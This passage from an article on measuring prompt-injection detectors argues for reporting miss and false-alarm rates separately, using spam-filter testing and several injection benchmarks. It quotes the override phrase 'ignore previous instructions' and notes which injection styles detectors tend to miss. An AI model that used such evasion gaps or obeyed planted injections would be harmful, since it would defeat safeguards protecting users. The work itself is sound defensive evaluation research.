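Suppose a developer lowered a detector's threshold and its recall in those seven groups rose from 80% to 90%. The higher recall alone would multiply the overall score by (0.9/0.8)^(7/19), or about 1.044. An increase of that size would raise HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score from 0.743 to 0.776 and move it from third place to first, ahead of detectors with 0.764 and 0.755. The extra false alarms would lower its scores only in the other twelve groups, and those scores would have to fall by almost 7% on average to cancel the gain.

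On its public leaderboard, HiveTrace, which developed the detector, also takes a harmonic mean within each group of datasets, so that one weak result pulls the group's score down. This still can't reveal false alarms in a group that has no benign prompts.

### What is known about PINT's mix

Lakera, a company that sells a prompt-injection detector, built the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) from 3,007 English inputs. The attacks come from public datasets and Lakera's own database. The benign inputs are chatbot messages, public documents and hard negatives. Lakera says the ratio of benign to malicious inputs "closely mirrors our real-world observations".

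In its announcement, Lakera doesn't say what was observed, over what period or in which applications, and it gives no count of benign or injected prompts. Lakera has a good reason to keep the inputs private, since developers could otherwise train on them, but it could publish the two totals without revealing any of the text.

For each of nine systems, Li and Liu report accuracy on PINT's benign inputs, accuracy on its injections, and an overall figure. For ProtectAI's second detector, these are 97.22%, 88.53% and 92.88%. The overall figure is the plain average of the other two for all nine systems. Ordinary accuracy would equal that average only if almost exactly half of the inputs were attacks. An even split would be surprising in real traffic, so the overall figure more likely gives the two classes equal weight whatever their sizes. If so, the ratio of attacks to benign inputs has no effect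 on the score.

The minimum recall implied by a PINT score of about 93% depends on how the score is calculated. If it averages the accuracy on each class, recall must be at least 86%. If it is ordinary accuracy and a tenth of the inputs are attacks, recall could be as low as 30%. Without the class counts, a reader also can't work out how many attacks the detector missed or how precisely the test measured its recall.

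The two class rates do allow a reader to calculate what ordinary accuracy would be with other mixes. For two of the systems that Li and Liu tested on PINT, it would be:

| Share of attacks | ProtectAI's second detector | Prompt Guard, first version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.4% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 70.6% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 89.5% |

Prompt Guard caught 94% of the injections but flagged more than half of the benign inputs. Its accuracy is little better than chance when the test set contains few attacks, but when 90% of the prompts are attacks, it matches the accuracy of a detector that raises far fewer false alarms.

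### How common injections are on the web

Public web pages are one of the few places where outsiders can look for injections at scale. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other texts that only discuss the subject. Their results give several different rates, depending on the unit:

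| Unit | With an injection | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | about 8 per million |
| Pages where someone other than the site's operator wrote the injection | 2,185 | 1.2 billion | about 2 per million |
| Hosts (individual web addresses such as www.example.com) | 285 | 24.8 million | about 11 per million |
| Phrase matches | 12,075 | 27,860 | 43% |

When a site's operator adds an injection to a template, it appears on every page that uses the template, so a single decision can add many pages to the count. Khodayari and colleagues therefore prefer to count hosts when the operator is responsible. But on a jobs site, many people may each have planted an injection in their own listing, and a count of hosts would treat all of those injections as one.

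Many of these injections also differ greatly from the attacks in test sets. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that a detector reading only the page's text would never receive. Khodayari and colleagues also sorted a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which included finds from two other search services, by purpose. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to extract private data, so counting only attempts at theft would exclude nearly the whole collection.

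The wording also repeats, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections in the larger collection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains. A test set could therefore include thousands of real web injections but few distinct attacks.

All these rates are probably too low, because a phrase search misses injections with unusual wording. The number of injections also changes over time. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. The number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts behind that percentage. We also can't apply the 32% to the page counts above, because Google put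 pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents in separate categories, while Khodayari and colleagues counted them all.

Neither study measures how often a detector in use would encounter an injection. An agent visits some pages far more often than others, and it may mostly read emails or company records that no web archive contains. The rate also depends on how text is filtered before it reaches the detector. If the detector screened every page in the crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about eight pages in a million would contain a known injection, and a detector that labeled every page benign would be 99.999% accurate. If it screened only the passages that matched their search phrases, 43% would be injections, almost the same share as in the AgentDojo replay.

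## Reporting missed attacks and false alarms separately, as spam-filter tests do

People who tested spam filters in the early 2000s had the same problem with accuracy, because the share of spam differed widely between test collections and losing a real message was usually worse than letting spam through. Researchers first tried weighting the two kinds of error differently when they calculated accuracy. In the larger tests, they later reported a separate rate for each kind of error.

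*Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Graham-Cumming, 2005) compares two filters on a test of 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. The first filter misses 70 spam messages and loses three legitimate ones. The second catches all the spam but loses 73 legitimate messages. Both are 99.27% accurate, but the first loses one legitimate message in 1,000 and the second loses about one in 40. Graham-Cumming calls the accuracy figure meaningless and instead lists the share of spam caught and the share of legitimate mail lost.

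In the terms used for injections, spam messages are the attacks and legitimate messages are the benign prompts.

### Weighting the errors

In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested a filter that estimates from a message's words how likely it is to be spam. Their collection, Ling-Spam, combined 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages that one of them had received, so 16.6% of it was spam. They counted each legitimate message λ times:

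weighted accuracy = (λ × legitimate messages delivered + spam caught) / (λ × all legitimate messages + all spam)

The value of λ depended on what happened to a blocked message. If the filter deleted the message, λ was 999. If the filter returned it and asked the sender to resend it to a private address, λ was 9 to account for the sender's trouble, or 1 if the recipient didn't mind causing that trouble.

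Weighted accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy on a test set with λ copies of every legitimate message. With λ at 999, spam makes up only 0.02% of that imaginary set, and having no filter at all scores 99.980%. Androutsopoulos and colleagues therefore also compared the cost of having no filter with the cost of using one:

total cost ratio = all spam / (λ × legitimate messages lost + spam missed)

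A total cost ratio below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter. With λ at 999, the plain version of their filter had a weighted accuracy of 99.912% but a total cost ratio of only 0.23. Its published precision and recall imply that it marked two of the 2,412 legitimate messages as spam. A version that first reduced words to their base forms made no such mistakes and caught 63.67% of the spam, for a ratio of 2.86. A single such mistake would have pushed that ratio below 1, because it would have counted as 999 errors, more than the 481 from using no filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail.

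The total cost ratio also depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Suppose a false alarm counts as much as nine missed attacks. On a test set with 10% attacks, detector B has a ratio of 0.18, so it looks much worse than no detector. With the same error rates on an evenly split set, its ratio is 1.43, so it looks better than no detector.

In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam also quote another researcher's objection that no evidence supports treating a lost legitimate message as 9 or 999 times worse than a missed spam message. They found that readers generally can't recover the two error rates from a total cost ratio alone, so readers can't recalculate the result with a different weight.

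Even with λ at 1, a filter could miss a lot of the spam in Ling-Spam and still have high accuracy. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* reports that Outlook's keyword rules had 91.0% accuracy on this collection, compared with 83.4% for no filter, but caught only 53% of the spam.

### Spam shares that vary between people and days

Spam has no single true share of email that a tester could use to avoid the problem. Fawcett pointed out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* in 2003 that spam made up anywhere from 16.6% to 88.2% of research collections, perhaps because people receive such different amounts. The share also changed from day to day, ranging from 32% to 90% within a month in one person's mailbox.

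Fawcett wanted to know how much this variation could matter when choosing a filter. He used a quantity that combines the share of spam with the costs of the two errors:

probability cost = (spam share × cost of a miss) / (spam share × cost of a miss + legitimate share × cost of a false alarm)

It runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the daily changes in that mailbox moved it between 0.04 and 0.47. That is almost half the scale, so the best filter on one day could easily be second best on another.

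### The TREC spam track

TREC is a series of evaluations of text-search systems organised by NIST. Its spam track began in 2005 with 53 filters and eight collections of email. The organisers, Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, left out accuracy and reported two percentages, named after "ham", the testers' word for legitimate mail:

hm% = legitimate messages blocked / all legitimate messages

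sm% = spam messages delivered / all spam messages

They compared these figures with a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. A buyer wants both to be low, but adding them together makes no sense.

Their study of one person's mail shows how misleading accuracy can be. It used all 49,086 messages that the person received over eight months, of which 81.6% were spam. Two of the filters did as follows:

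| Filter | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.08% (7 messages) | 6.63% (2,656 messages) | 94.6% |
| CRM114 | 3.26% (295 messages) | 0.99% (397 messages) | 98.6% |

CRM114 was four points more accurate than Bogofilter, but it lost 42 times as many legitimate messages. Its accuracy was higher because it caught more spam, which made up four fifths of the mail. Cormack and Lynam also calculated the results with each filter's threshold set to maximise accuracy. Bogofilter would then lose 1.25% of legitimate mail, or about 113 messages instead of seven.

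The organisers still wanted a single figure for ranking filters, and they chose one that doesn't depend on the mix. The logistic average, lam%, converts each percentage to log-odds, averages the two and converts the result back:

lam% = logit⁻¹((logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)) / 2), where logit(x) = log(x / (100% − x))

Halving the odds of either error improves the logistic average by the same amount. This avoids choosing a λ, but it can produce odd rankings when one error rate is close to zero. In a mailbox with 11% spam, Bogofilter lost none of the 6,231 legitimate messages and missed 73% of the spam. Its accuracy was about 92%, three points above having no filter, which makes it a close match for detector A. A filter from the Jozef Stefan Institute lost ten legitimate messages and missed only 12% of the spam. Bogofilter had the better logistic average, 1.15% against 1.44%. The averages alone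 do not show that it missed six times as much spam.

The track also ran filters over mail in the order it arrived. A filter classified each message, then learned the correct answer before receiving the next. Many earlier studies had split messages at random into training and test sets. Cormack and Lynam give the example of five nearly identical spam messages that arrive within a short time. In real use, a filter may miss the first and learn to catch the others. After a random split, the training set will almost certainly contain some of the five, so the test never shows how the filter handles a new kind of message.

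Keeping the messages in time order can also show a filter gradually getting worse. Over the eight months of mail, the estimated share of spam missed by a version of SpamAssassin with fixed rules rose from 7.7% to 11.4%, apparently because the spam had become harder to recognise.

### Virus Bulletin's current test

Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, still scores spam filters on both kinds of error. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe a test that ran for 16 days in May 2026. It used 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. The score is

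final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false-positive rate

In the weighted false-positive rate, a blocked newsletter counts as a fifth of a blocked legitimate email, and the total that newsletters can add is capped. To pass, a product needs a final score of at least 98 and acceptable delivery times. A higher award requires a catch rate of at least 99.5% and no blocked legitimate emails, so a better catch rate can't make up for false alarms.

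One product, Rspamd Premium, caught 92.960% of the spam and wrongly marked two of the 1,177 legitimate emails as spam. Its weighted false-positive rate was about 0.168%, and its final score was 92.118, well short of a pass. Its accuracy, excluding newsletters, was 93.0%. A program that marked every message as spam would have been 98.8% accurate on the same mail, but its final score would have been about −396.

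Accuracy can be written in the same form as Virus Bulletin's score:

accuracy = (1 − π) + π × (recall − ((1 − π) / π) × FPR)

Both formulas subtract a multiple of the false-positive rate from the share of spam or attacks caught. In Virus Bulletin's formula, the multiple is always 5. In accuracy, it depends on the makeup of the test set, because it equals the number of benign examples per attack. It is 9 when a tenth of the examples are attacks, 1 when half are, and 0.012 for Virus Bulletin's mail.

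Virus Bulletin's weight of 5 is debatable too. Its test has so few legitimate emails that blocking one lowers the score as much as missing about 412 spam messages. But the review publishes both rates and the underlying counts, so readers can apply a different weight.

### Detectors A and B with two rates

The measures from these spam tests give the following results for detectors A and B on the original 1,000 prompts:

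| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% | Tie |
| Miss rate (sm%) | 61% | 10% | B |
| FPR (hm%) | 1% | 6.7% | A |
| Total cost ratio, λ = 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | Tie |
| Total cost ratio, λ = 9 | 0.70 | 0.18 | A |
| Logistic average (lower is better) | 11.2% | 8.2% | B |
| Catch rate − 5 × FPR | 34 | 56.7 | B |

Detectors A and B have the same accuracy, but their separate error rates show that B catches 51 percentage points more of the attacks and flags 5.67 points more of the benign prompts. The first difference is nine times the second, so A and B tie under any score that subtracts nine times the false-positive rate from recall. Accuracy weights the errors this way when 10% of the prompts are attacks. Other weightings can change which detector ranks higher. B is well ahead with Virus Bulletin's multiple of 5, but A is ahead with any multiple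 above 9.

A report could give both results in one line: "recall 39% (39 of 100 attacks), FPR 1% (9 of 900 benign prompts)". Readers could then calculate every other figure in the table, including the accuracy.

### What carries over to prompt injection

Separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms are useful for injection detectors, as they are for spam filters, because each rate is calculated within one class, so changing the number of attacks isn't expected to change either rate. Separate rates also let a tester use collections that contain only one class. Liu includes 7,504 ordinary texts, such as emails and web pages, with no attacks among them. A reader can compare the false-alarm rate on these texts directly with the rate on harmless tool outputs, even though the two sets contain different shares of attacks.

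Other recent work on injections follows the same practice. *PVDetector* (2026) tests detectors for agents with a specific purpose and uses two measures, the false-positive rate and the miss rate. It first adjusts thresholds on 100 benign queries so that detectors flag at most 1% of them. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate separately on harmless text about security, which showed them that a high F1 score could hide frequent false alarms on such text.

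The rates are independent of the mix only if the detector itself stays the same. The TREC organisers showed this by running filters on the same public collection with some of the spam or legitimate mail removed at random. One entry, a version of CRM114, had these results:

| Mail in the test | Share of spam | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legitimate mail, a quarter of the spam | 25% | 0.22% | 6.76% |
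| Full collection | 57% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| A quarter of the legitimate mail, all the spam | 84% | 5.98% | 0.59% |

Both rates changed greatly because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. After receiving mostly spam, it became much more likely to label a message as spam.

If a detector's model and threshold are fixed, the share of attacks in the test set doesn't affect its rate of missed attacks or false alarms. But if the developer trains the detector on a particular mix of attacks and harmless inputs, or chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on that mix, the mix affects both rates. A report should therefore include both rates and how the developer chose the threshold.

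### Where injection tests have weaker data

The best spam tests used complete mailboxes, so the proportion of spam matched what the owner had received. The mailboxes held thousands of spam messages, and the owner could say which messages were unwanted. Injection tests rarely have any of these advantages.

Prompt-injection test sets usually draw their prompts from several unrelated sources. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, combines samples from five public collections with a set built from templates. The template set contains 30 attacks, made by inserting five styles of attack into six kinds of document, and 50 harmless texts made from the same templates. Using the same templates for both classes is sensible because, when attacks and harmless prompts come from different sources, a detector may tell them apart by length, formatting or subject. It could then miss few attacks and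 raise few false alarms without recognising injections.

Cormack and Lynam tried several real filters on Ling-Spam, an assembled collection whose messages had no headers or line breaks. SpamProbe missed 31.3% of the spam, compared with 1.03% in the eight months of real mail. It flagged no legitimate messages as spam, so its accuracy on Ling-Spam was still 94.8%. SpamAssassin missed 95.4% of the spam. Reporting the two error rates separately made these failures easy to see, but neither filter's miss rate on Ling-Spam was much use for predicting how it would perform in a mailbox.

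TREC's public collection turned out better. The organisers combined about 43,000 messages from Enron employees with about 50,000 newer spam messages. They changed names, dates and headers so that the spam appeared to have reached Enron's server in the same period, then looked for and removed remaining clues, such as incorrect daylight-saving times. In a preliminary analysis, results on this collection differed from those on private mailboxes no more than the mailboxes' results differed from each other, though the organisers had expected large differences. An assembled set can evidently be good enough, but few builders of injection sets have a private stream of real attacks to check theirs against.

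Labeling errors are another weakness. Even the owner of the eight-month mailbox had left 421 spam messages marked as legitimate. Uncorrected, these errors would have counted correct detections as false alarms and made the best filters' false-positive rates more than ten times too high. Cormack and Lynam corrected the labels by running several filters and asking the owner to recheck every message on which a filter disagreed with the label.

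Nobody routinely labels the text that reaches an injection detector. Email users notice spam that reaches their inbox, but an agent's user may never read the web page or tool output that contained an attack. An operator could copy the TREC method by running several detectors on a sample of traffic and reviewing the cases where they disagree. This would still leave out any attack that all the detectors missed.

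Without labels, recall is much harder to estimate than the false-positive rate. If attacks are rare, nearly everything in a sample of real traffic is benign, so the share of inputs that a detector flags is close to its false-positive rate. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, that share differs from the false-positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. An operator can therefore estimate the false-positive rate from real traffic with little labelling. To estimate recall, the operator has to find or write attacks, and the result depends heavily on which ones.

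A single miss can also matter more in prompt injection than in spam filtering. Spam is sent in bulk, so a filter that stops 98% of it is mostly successful. An attacker who wants one agent to forward one confidential file may need only one success, and can keep changing the text until something works. If B had a 10% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. For A, two attempts would give an 85% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who can see which ones fail may do better than this.

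Spammers also adapt. Fawcett describes them splitting words with punctuation, as in "v.ia.g.ra", and hiding meaningless code inside words. But a spam tester could collect each new trick from ordinary mail within days, while a targeted injection may never reach anyone who builds test sets. Reported recall is therefore best read as the share of known attacks that the detector catches.

### When neither detector is better on both rates

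Readers can often choose between detectors from these two rates alone, even when nobody knows how common attacks are in real use. A third detector that caught 92% of attacks and flagged 5% of benign prompts would miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms than B. It would therefore be the better choice regardless of the share of attacks or how harmful each kind of error was. This assumes only that the test prompts resemble those in real use closely enough for the detectors to rank the same on both rates.

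A and B can't be ranked this way, because each is better on one rate. Graham-Cumming found the same situation with two real filters. CRM114 caught 97.56% of spam and lost 0.39% of legitimate mail, while SpamProbe caught 96.57% and lost 0.14%. If 65% of messages were spam, CRM114 would be the better choice unless losing a legitimate message were more than about seven times as bad as missing a spam message.

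If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the choice between A and B depends on whether there are more or fewer than nine benign inputs per attack. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 900. B is then the better choice for a developer who expects one attack in a hundred inputs, and A is better for one who expects one in a million. Neither developer needs a precise estimate, but both need a rough idea of the mix of inputs and the relative harm of the two errors to choose a detector from its error rates.

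The developer may also be able to change the detectors. Each pair of rates describes a detector at one threshold, and A might catch far more attacks with a lower one. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, shows how to combine several classifiers into a hybrid that performs at least as well as the best of them, whatever the mix and however serious each kind of error is. A developer with both A and B could therefore keep both and adjust the balance between them as they learn more about the traffic.

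## Breaking results down by kind of attack and kind of benign text

Adding more attacks of the same sort to a test set isn't expected to change recall, but adding a different sort can. Recall is an average over the kinds of attack in the set, and the false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of benign text. Each kind counts in proportion to its share of its class:

overall recall = sum over all kinds of (share of the attacks × recall on that kind)

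Suppose a test set has 90 attacks of a common kind and 10 of a rare kind. A detector that catches all 90 common attacks and 5 of the rare ones has a recall of 95%. If the two kinds were equally common, its recall would be 75%.

The earlier formula for the lowest recall that an accuracy figure allows has a counterpart here:

lowest recall on one kind = (overall recall − (1 − share)) / share

A detector with an overall recall of 95% could have a recall as low as 50% on a kind of attack that makes up a tenth of the attacks. Detector B's overall recall is 90%, so it could miss every attack of such a kind. Its false-positive rate of 6.7% could come entirely from flagging 60 harmless questions about computer security.

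### Pooled averages and averages over kinds

A real case comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, who collected attacks on agents that browse the web. They tested several detectors on 991 pieces of text from five published attacks, and noted whether each piece contained an explicit instruction. One detector, PromptArmor, asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. Its published rates imply these counts:

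| Attack | Texts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-adv, image captions with an explicit instruction | 94 | 38 | 40% |
| VWA-adv, image captions without one | 204 | 0 | 0% |
| EIA, hidden page elements with an explicit instruction | 62 | 57 | 92% |
| EIA, hidden page elements without one | 186 | 0 | 0% |
| Pop-up, text in pop-up windows | 216 | 2 | 1% |
| WASP, forum posts and issue reports | 84 | 51 | 61% |
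| VPI, emails and messages | 31 | 17 | 55% |
| VPI, other web text | 114 | 109 | 96% |
| **All** | **991** | **274** | **28%** |

The 28% is a pooled average, in which every text counts equally. The plain mean of the eight rows above it is 43%. If we first merge the rows that belong to the same attack, the mean over the five attacks is 37%. All three figures correctly summarize the same results. The pooled average depends on how many examples of each attack the testers collected, and the other two depend on how finely they divided the attacks.

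The rows are more useful than any of the averages. PromptArmor caught two of the 606 texts in its three worst rows and 71% of the rest. Liu and colleagues explain that the texts it missed either contain no explicit instruction or obscure the instruction with surrounding text. When they rewrote the WASP attacks to remove explicit instructions, PromptArmor's recall fell by about half, which supports their explanation.

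Results for different kinds of attack and benign text can vary widely even when the pooled average and the plain mean are close. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a classifier on 17 datasets and found an accuracy of 81.8% when weighting them by size and 80.6% when weighting them equally. Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

### Testing on datasets left out of training

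Fomin was mainly concerned that developers usually train and test a detector on different prompts from the same datasets. The detector can then learn to recognise each dataset. Of the 17 datasets, six contained only attacks and five only benign text, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

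To measure the effect, Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, leaving out one whole dataset each time and then testing on it. For three datasets with their own official test prompts, the results with Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
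| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the differences are approximate. The cause of the drop is less certain than the drop. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to be dataset-specific shortcuts, but removing them hardly changed the overall result, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Results also varied within a single category of attack. Among indirect injections, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks planted in tool responses, but 71.4% of those from the LLMail-Inject email contest and about 63% of those from BIPIA. With a smaller language model, Qwen 3.5 2B, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A row labelled "indirect injection" may still be too coarse, so a report should name the datasets that the row covers.

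Fomin compared the classifier with existing ways of screening prompts:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract a password caught | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Plain harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
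| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The three existing systems caught between 7% and 37% of indirect injections. Fomin's classifier caught 67% without ever being trained on the dataset it was tested on, but it also raised more false alarms. With a higher threshold, it caught 53% and had a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

The mix of attacks could easily change the ranking of these systems. Llama Guard would look excellent on a set made mostly of harmful requests, although such requests need not be injections. Prompt Guard 2 would look perfect on a set of password attacks. The judge's results also depend on its instructions. On a smaller sample, its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the version with 93% recall flagged 19% of benign prompts.

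### Dividing the same attacks in different ways

A small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* shows how uneven results can be for different attack goals. It uses 50 invented business documents, such as emails and meeting notes, 30 of which contain an injection. A combination of detectors caught 22 of the 30:

| Goal of the injection | Caught |
|---|---|
| Send data to an outsider | 6 of 6 |
| Give the model a new role | 6 of 6 |
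| Misuse a tool | 6 of 6 |
| Override the model's instructions | 3 of 6 |
| Reveal the system prompt (the developer's own instructions) | 1 of 6 |

With six attacks per goal, each rate is very uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. The detectors most often missed attacks that read like ordinary workplace requests, such as asking the model to display its system prompt so that an auditor could check it. Because every goal has the same number of attacks, the pooled recall and the plain mean of the per-goal rates are both 73%. If half of the attacks had instead tried to reveal the system prompt, with the rest split evenly among the other goals, the same rates would give a recall of 52%.

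One of the combined detectors looks for a sudden change in writing style. It scored perfectly on an earlier set of documents, where the injections were commands in capital letters. But it caught none of the 30 attacks here, which matched the tone of the text around them.

Shire and Kim found much more even results across kinds of attack in PIDS-Bench. They divided attacks into six kinds by method, including direct override, role play and encoded text. They trained detectors from two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and both caught at least 95.8% of each kind. The detectors caught at least 99.7% of attempts to extract protected content or system information, compared with one in six for the similar category in *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

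The training data probably explains much of this difference. The PIDS-Bench attacks came from the same sources as the detectors' training examples, although Shire and Kim made sure that rewritten versions of the same prompt did not appear in both. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the tool injections and encoded attacks in both sets, so Shire and Kim treat recall on those two kinds as an upper limit.

They also tested attacks by subject, and here the results were far from even. GPT-4o mini wrote 250 new attacks in the vocabulary of each of four fields:

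| Field | DistilBERT's recall | DistilBERT's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Programming | 43.5% | 2.9% |

These are averages over five training runs, and the two bad results varied a lot between runs. DistilBERT missed most attacks about programming and raised too many false alarms in law. A developer who saw only the breakdown by method would miss both weaknesses, so it is worth dividing the results in other ways too, particularly by subject and by where the text came from.

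Testers sometimes disagree about whether a kind of text is an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each of three detectors' thresholds on one dataset and kept it fixed. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and kinds of attack. Biswas used two groups of BIPIA attacks, one that inserts scams or misinformation and another that changes the form of the answer, for example by translating or encoding it. Biswas left out instructions to do harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to pass them.

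Liu kept a similar group of attacks, instructions to do an unrelated task, in the tests of detectors for agents. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach shown caught at most 20%. Including this group lowers the BIPIA recall of almost every detector. The case for including it is stronger for an agent, which shouldn't follow instructions from strangers, than for a filter meant to stop harmful content. If a report gives the group its own row, readers can decide whether to count it.

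### Hard negatives and NotInject

False alarm rates vary just as much between kinds of benign text. A detector may pass nearly all ordinary prompts and still flag a large share of hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks.

Li and Liu's NotInject measures one cause of such errors, which is that a detector may react to a trigger word such as "ignore" rather than to the meaning of the sentence. The set consists of harmless sentences built around words common in attacks.

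ProtectAI's second detector flagged 14% of ordinary benign prompts but 43% of the NotInject sentences. For example, it flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

Li and Liu also tried to fix the problem in their own detector. They gave the trained detector every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find the ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words, and retrained the detector with these sentences added. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

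However, GPT-4o mini wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject test sentences, each with one to three trigger words, so the improvement may be smaller on harmless text from other sources. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may understate false alarms in specialised fields such as medicine and finance. They later released this detector as PIGuard.

### False alarms on security-related prompts

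PIDS-Bench allows a more direct test of whether such a fix also works on other text. Its 1,472 hard negatives discuss topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of them for the test and took the other 872 from three public collections of prompts and conversations. They chose those 872 by topic, not by whether a detector had flagged them. Two people separately checked 200 of the labels and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in all but one case.

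On the main test, the DeBERTa detector had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of benign prompts. On the hard negatives from public collections, it flagged 31.4%. Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives to the training data, written in a similar way to the 600 test prompts, and trained the detector again:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the main test | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| False-positive rate, prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
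| False-positive rate, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| False-positive rate, both together | 38.3% | 18.4% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the test but left the others as they were. The overall rate hides this difference, suggesting only that the training halved the problem. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate on the public prompts fell slightly, from 46.1% to 39.0%, though Shire and Kim consider this change suggestive rather than established. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. They didn't try adding prompts chosen from public collections, which might work better.

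The 31.4% is itself an average across three collections of prompts. The DeBERTa detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 664 of the 872 prompts, so its rate largely determines the average. If each collection counted equally, the average would be 20%. Shire and Kim designed this set to provoke false alarms, so none of these figures estimates how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic.

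A text's format also affects the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim took 333 of the benign hard negatives and wrapped each in JSON, a structured format that tools often use for output. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of them. This is a serious concern for agents, which mostly read tool output.

### Detectors tested on the output of tools

Liu tested 15 detectors on exactly this kind of text, using the replayed tasks from AgentDojo and τ-bench described earlier. Liu compared the results with those on BIPIA, whose attacks sit in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of that benchmark's benign texts, then measured the share of attacks it caught. Six of the detectors did as follows:

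| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| ProtectAI's second detector | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. A team that chose it for its BIPIA score could leave its agent almost unprotected against the attacks in AgentDojo. Results also differed between the two agent benchmarks. Prismor caught most of the attacks in AgentDojo and few in τ-bench, while Sheltron did the opposite.

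False alarms were more consistent. With the default thresholds, the same detectors flagged these shares of benign tool outputs:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| ProtectAI's second detector | 30.1% | 66.9% |

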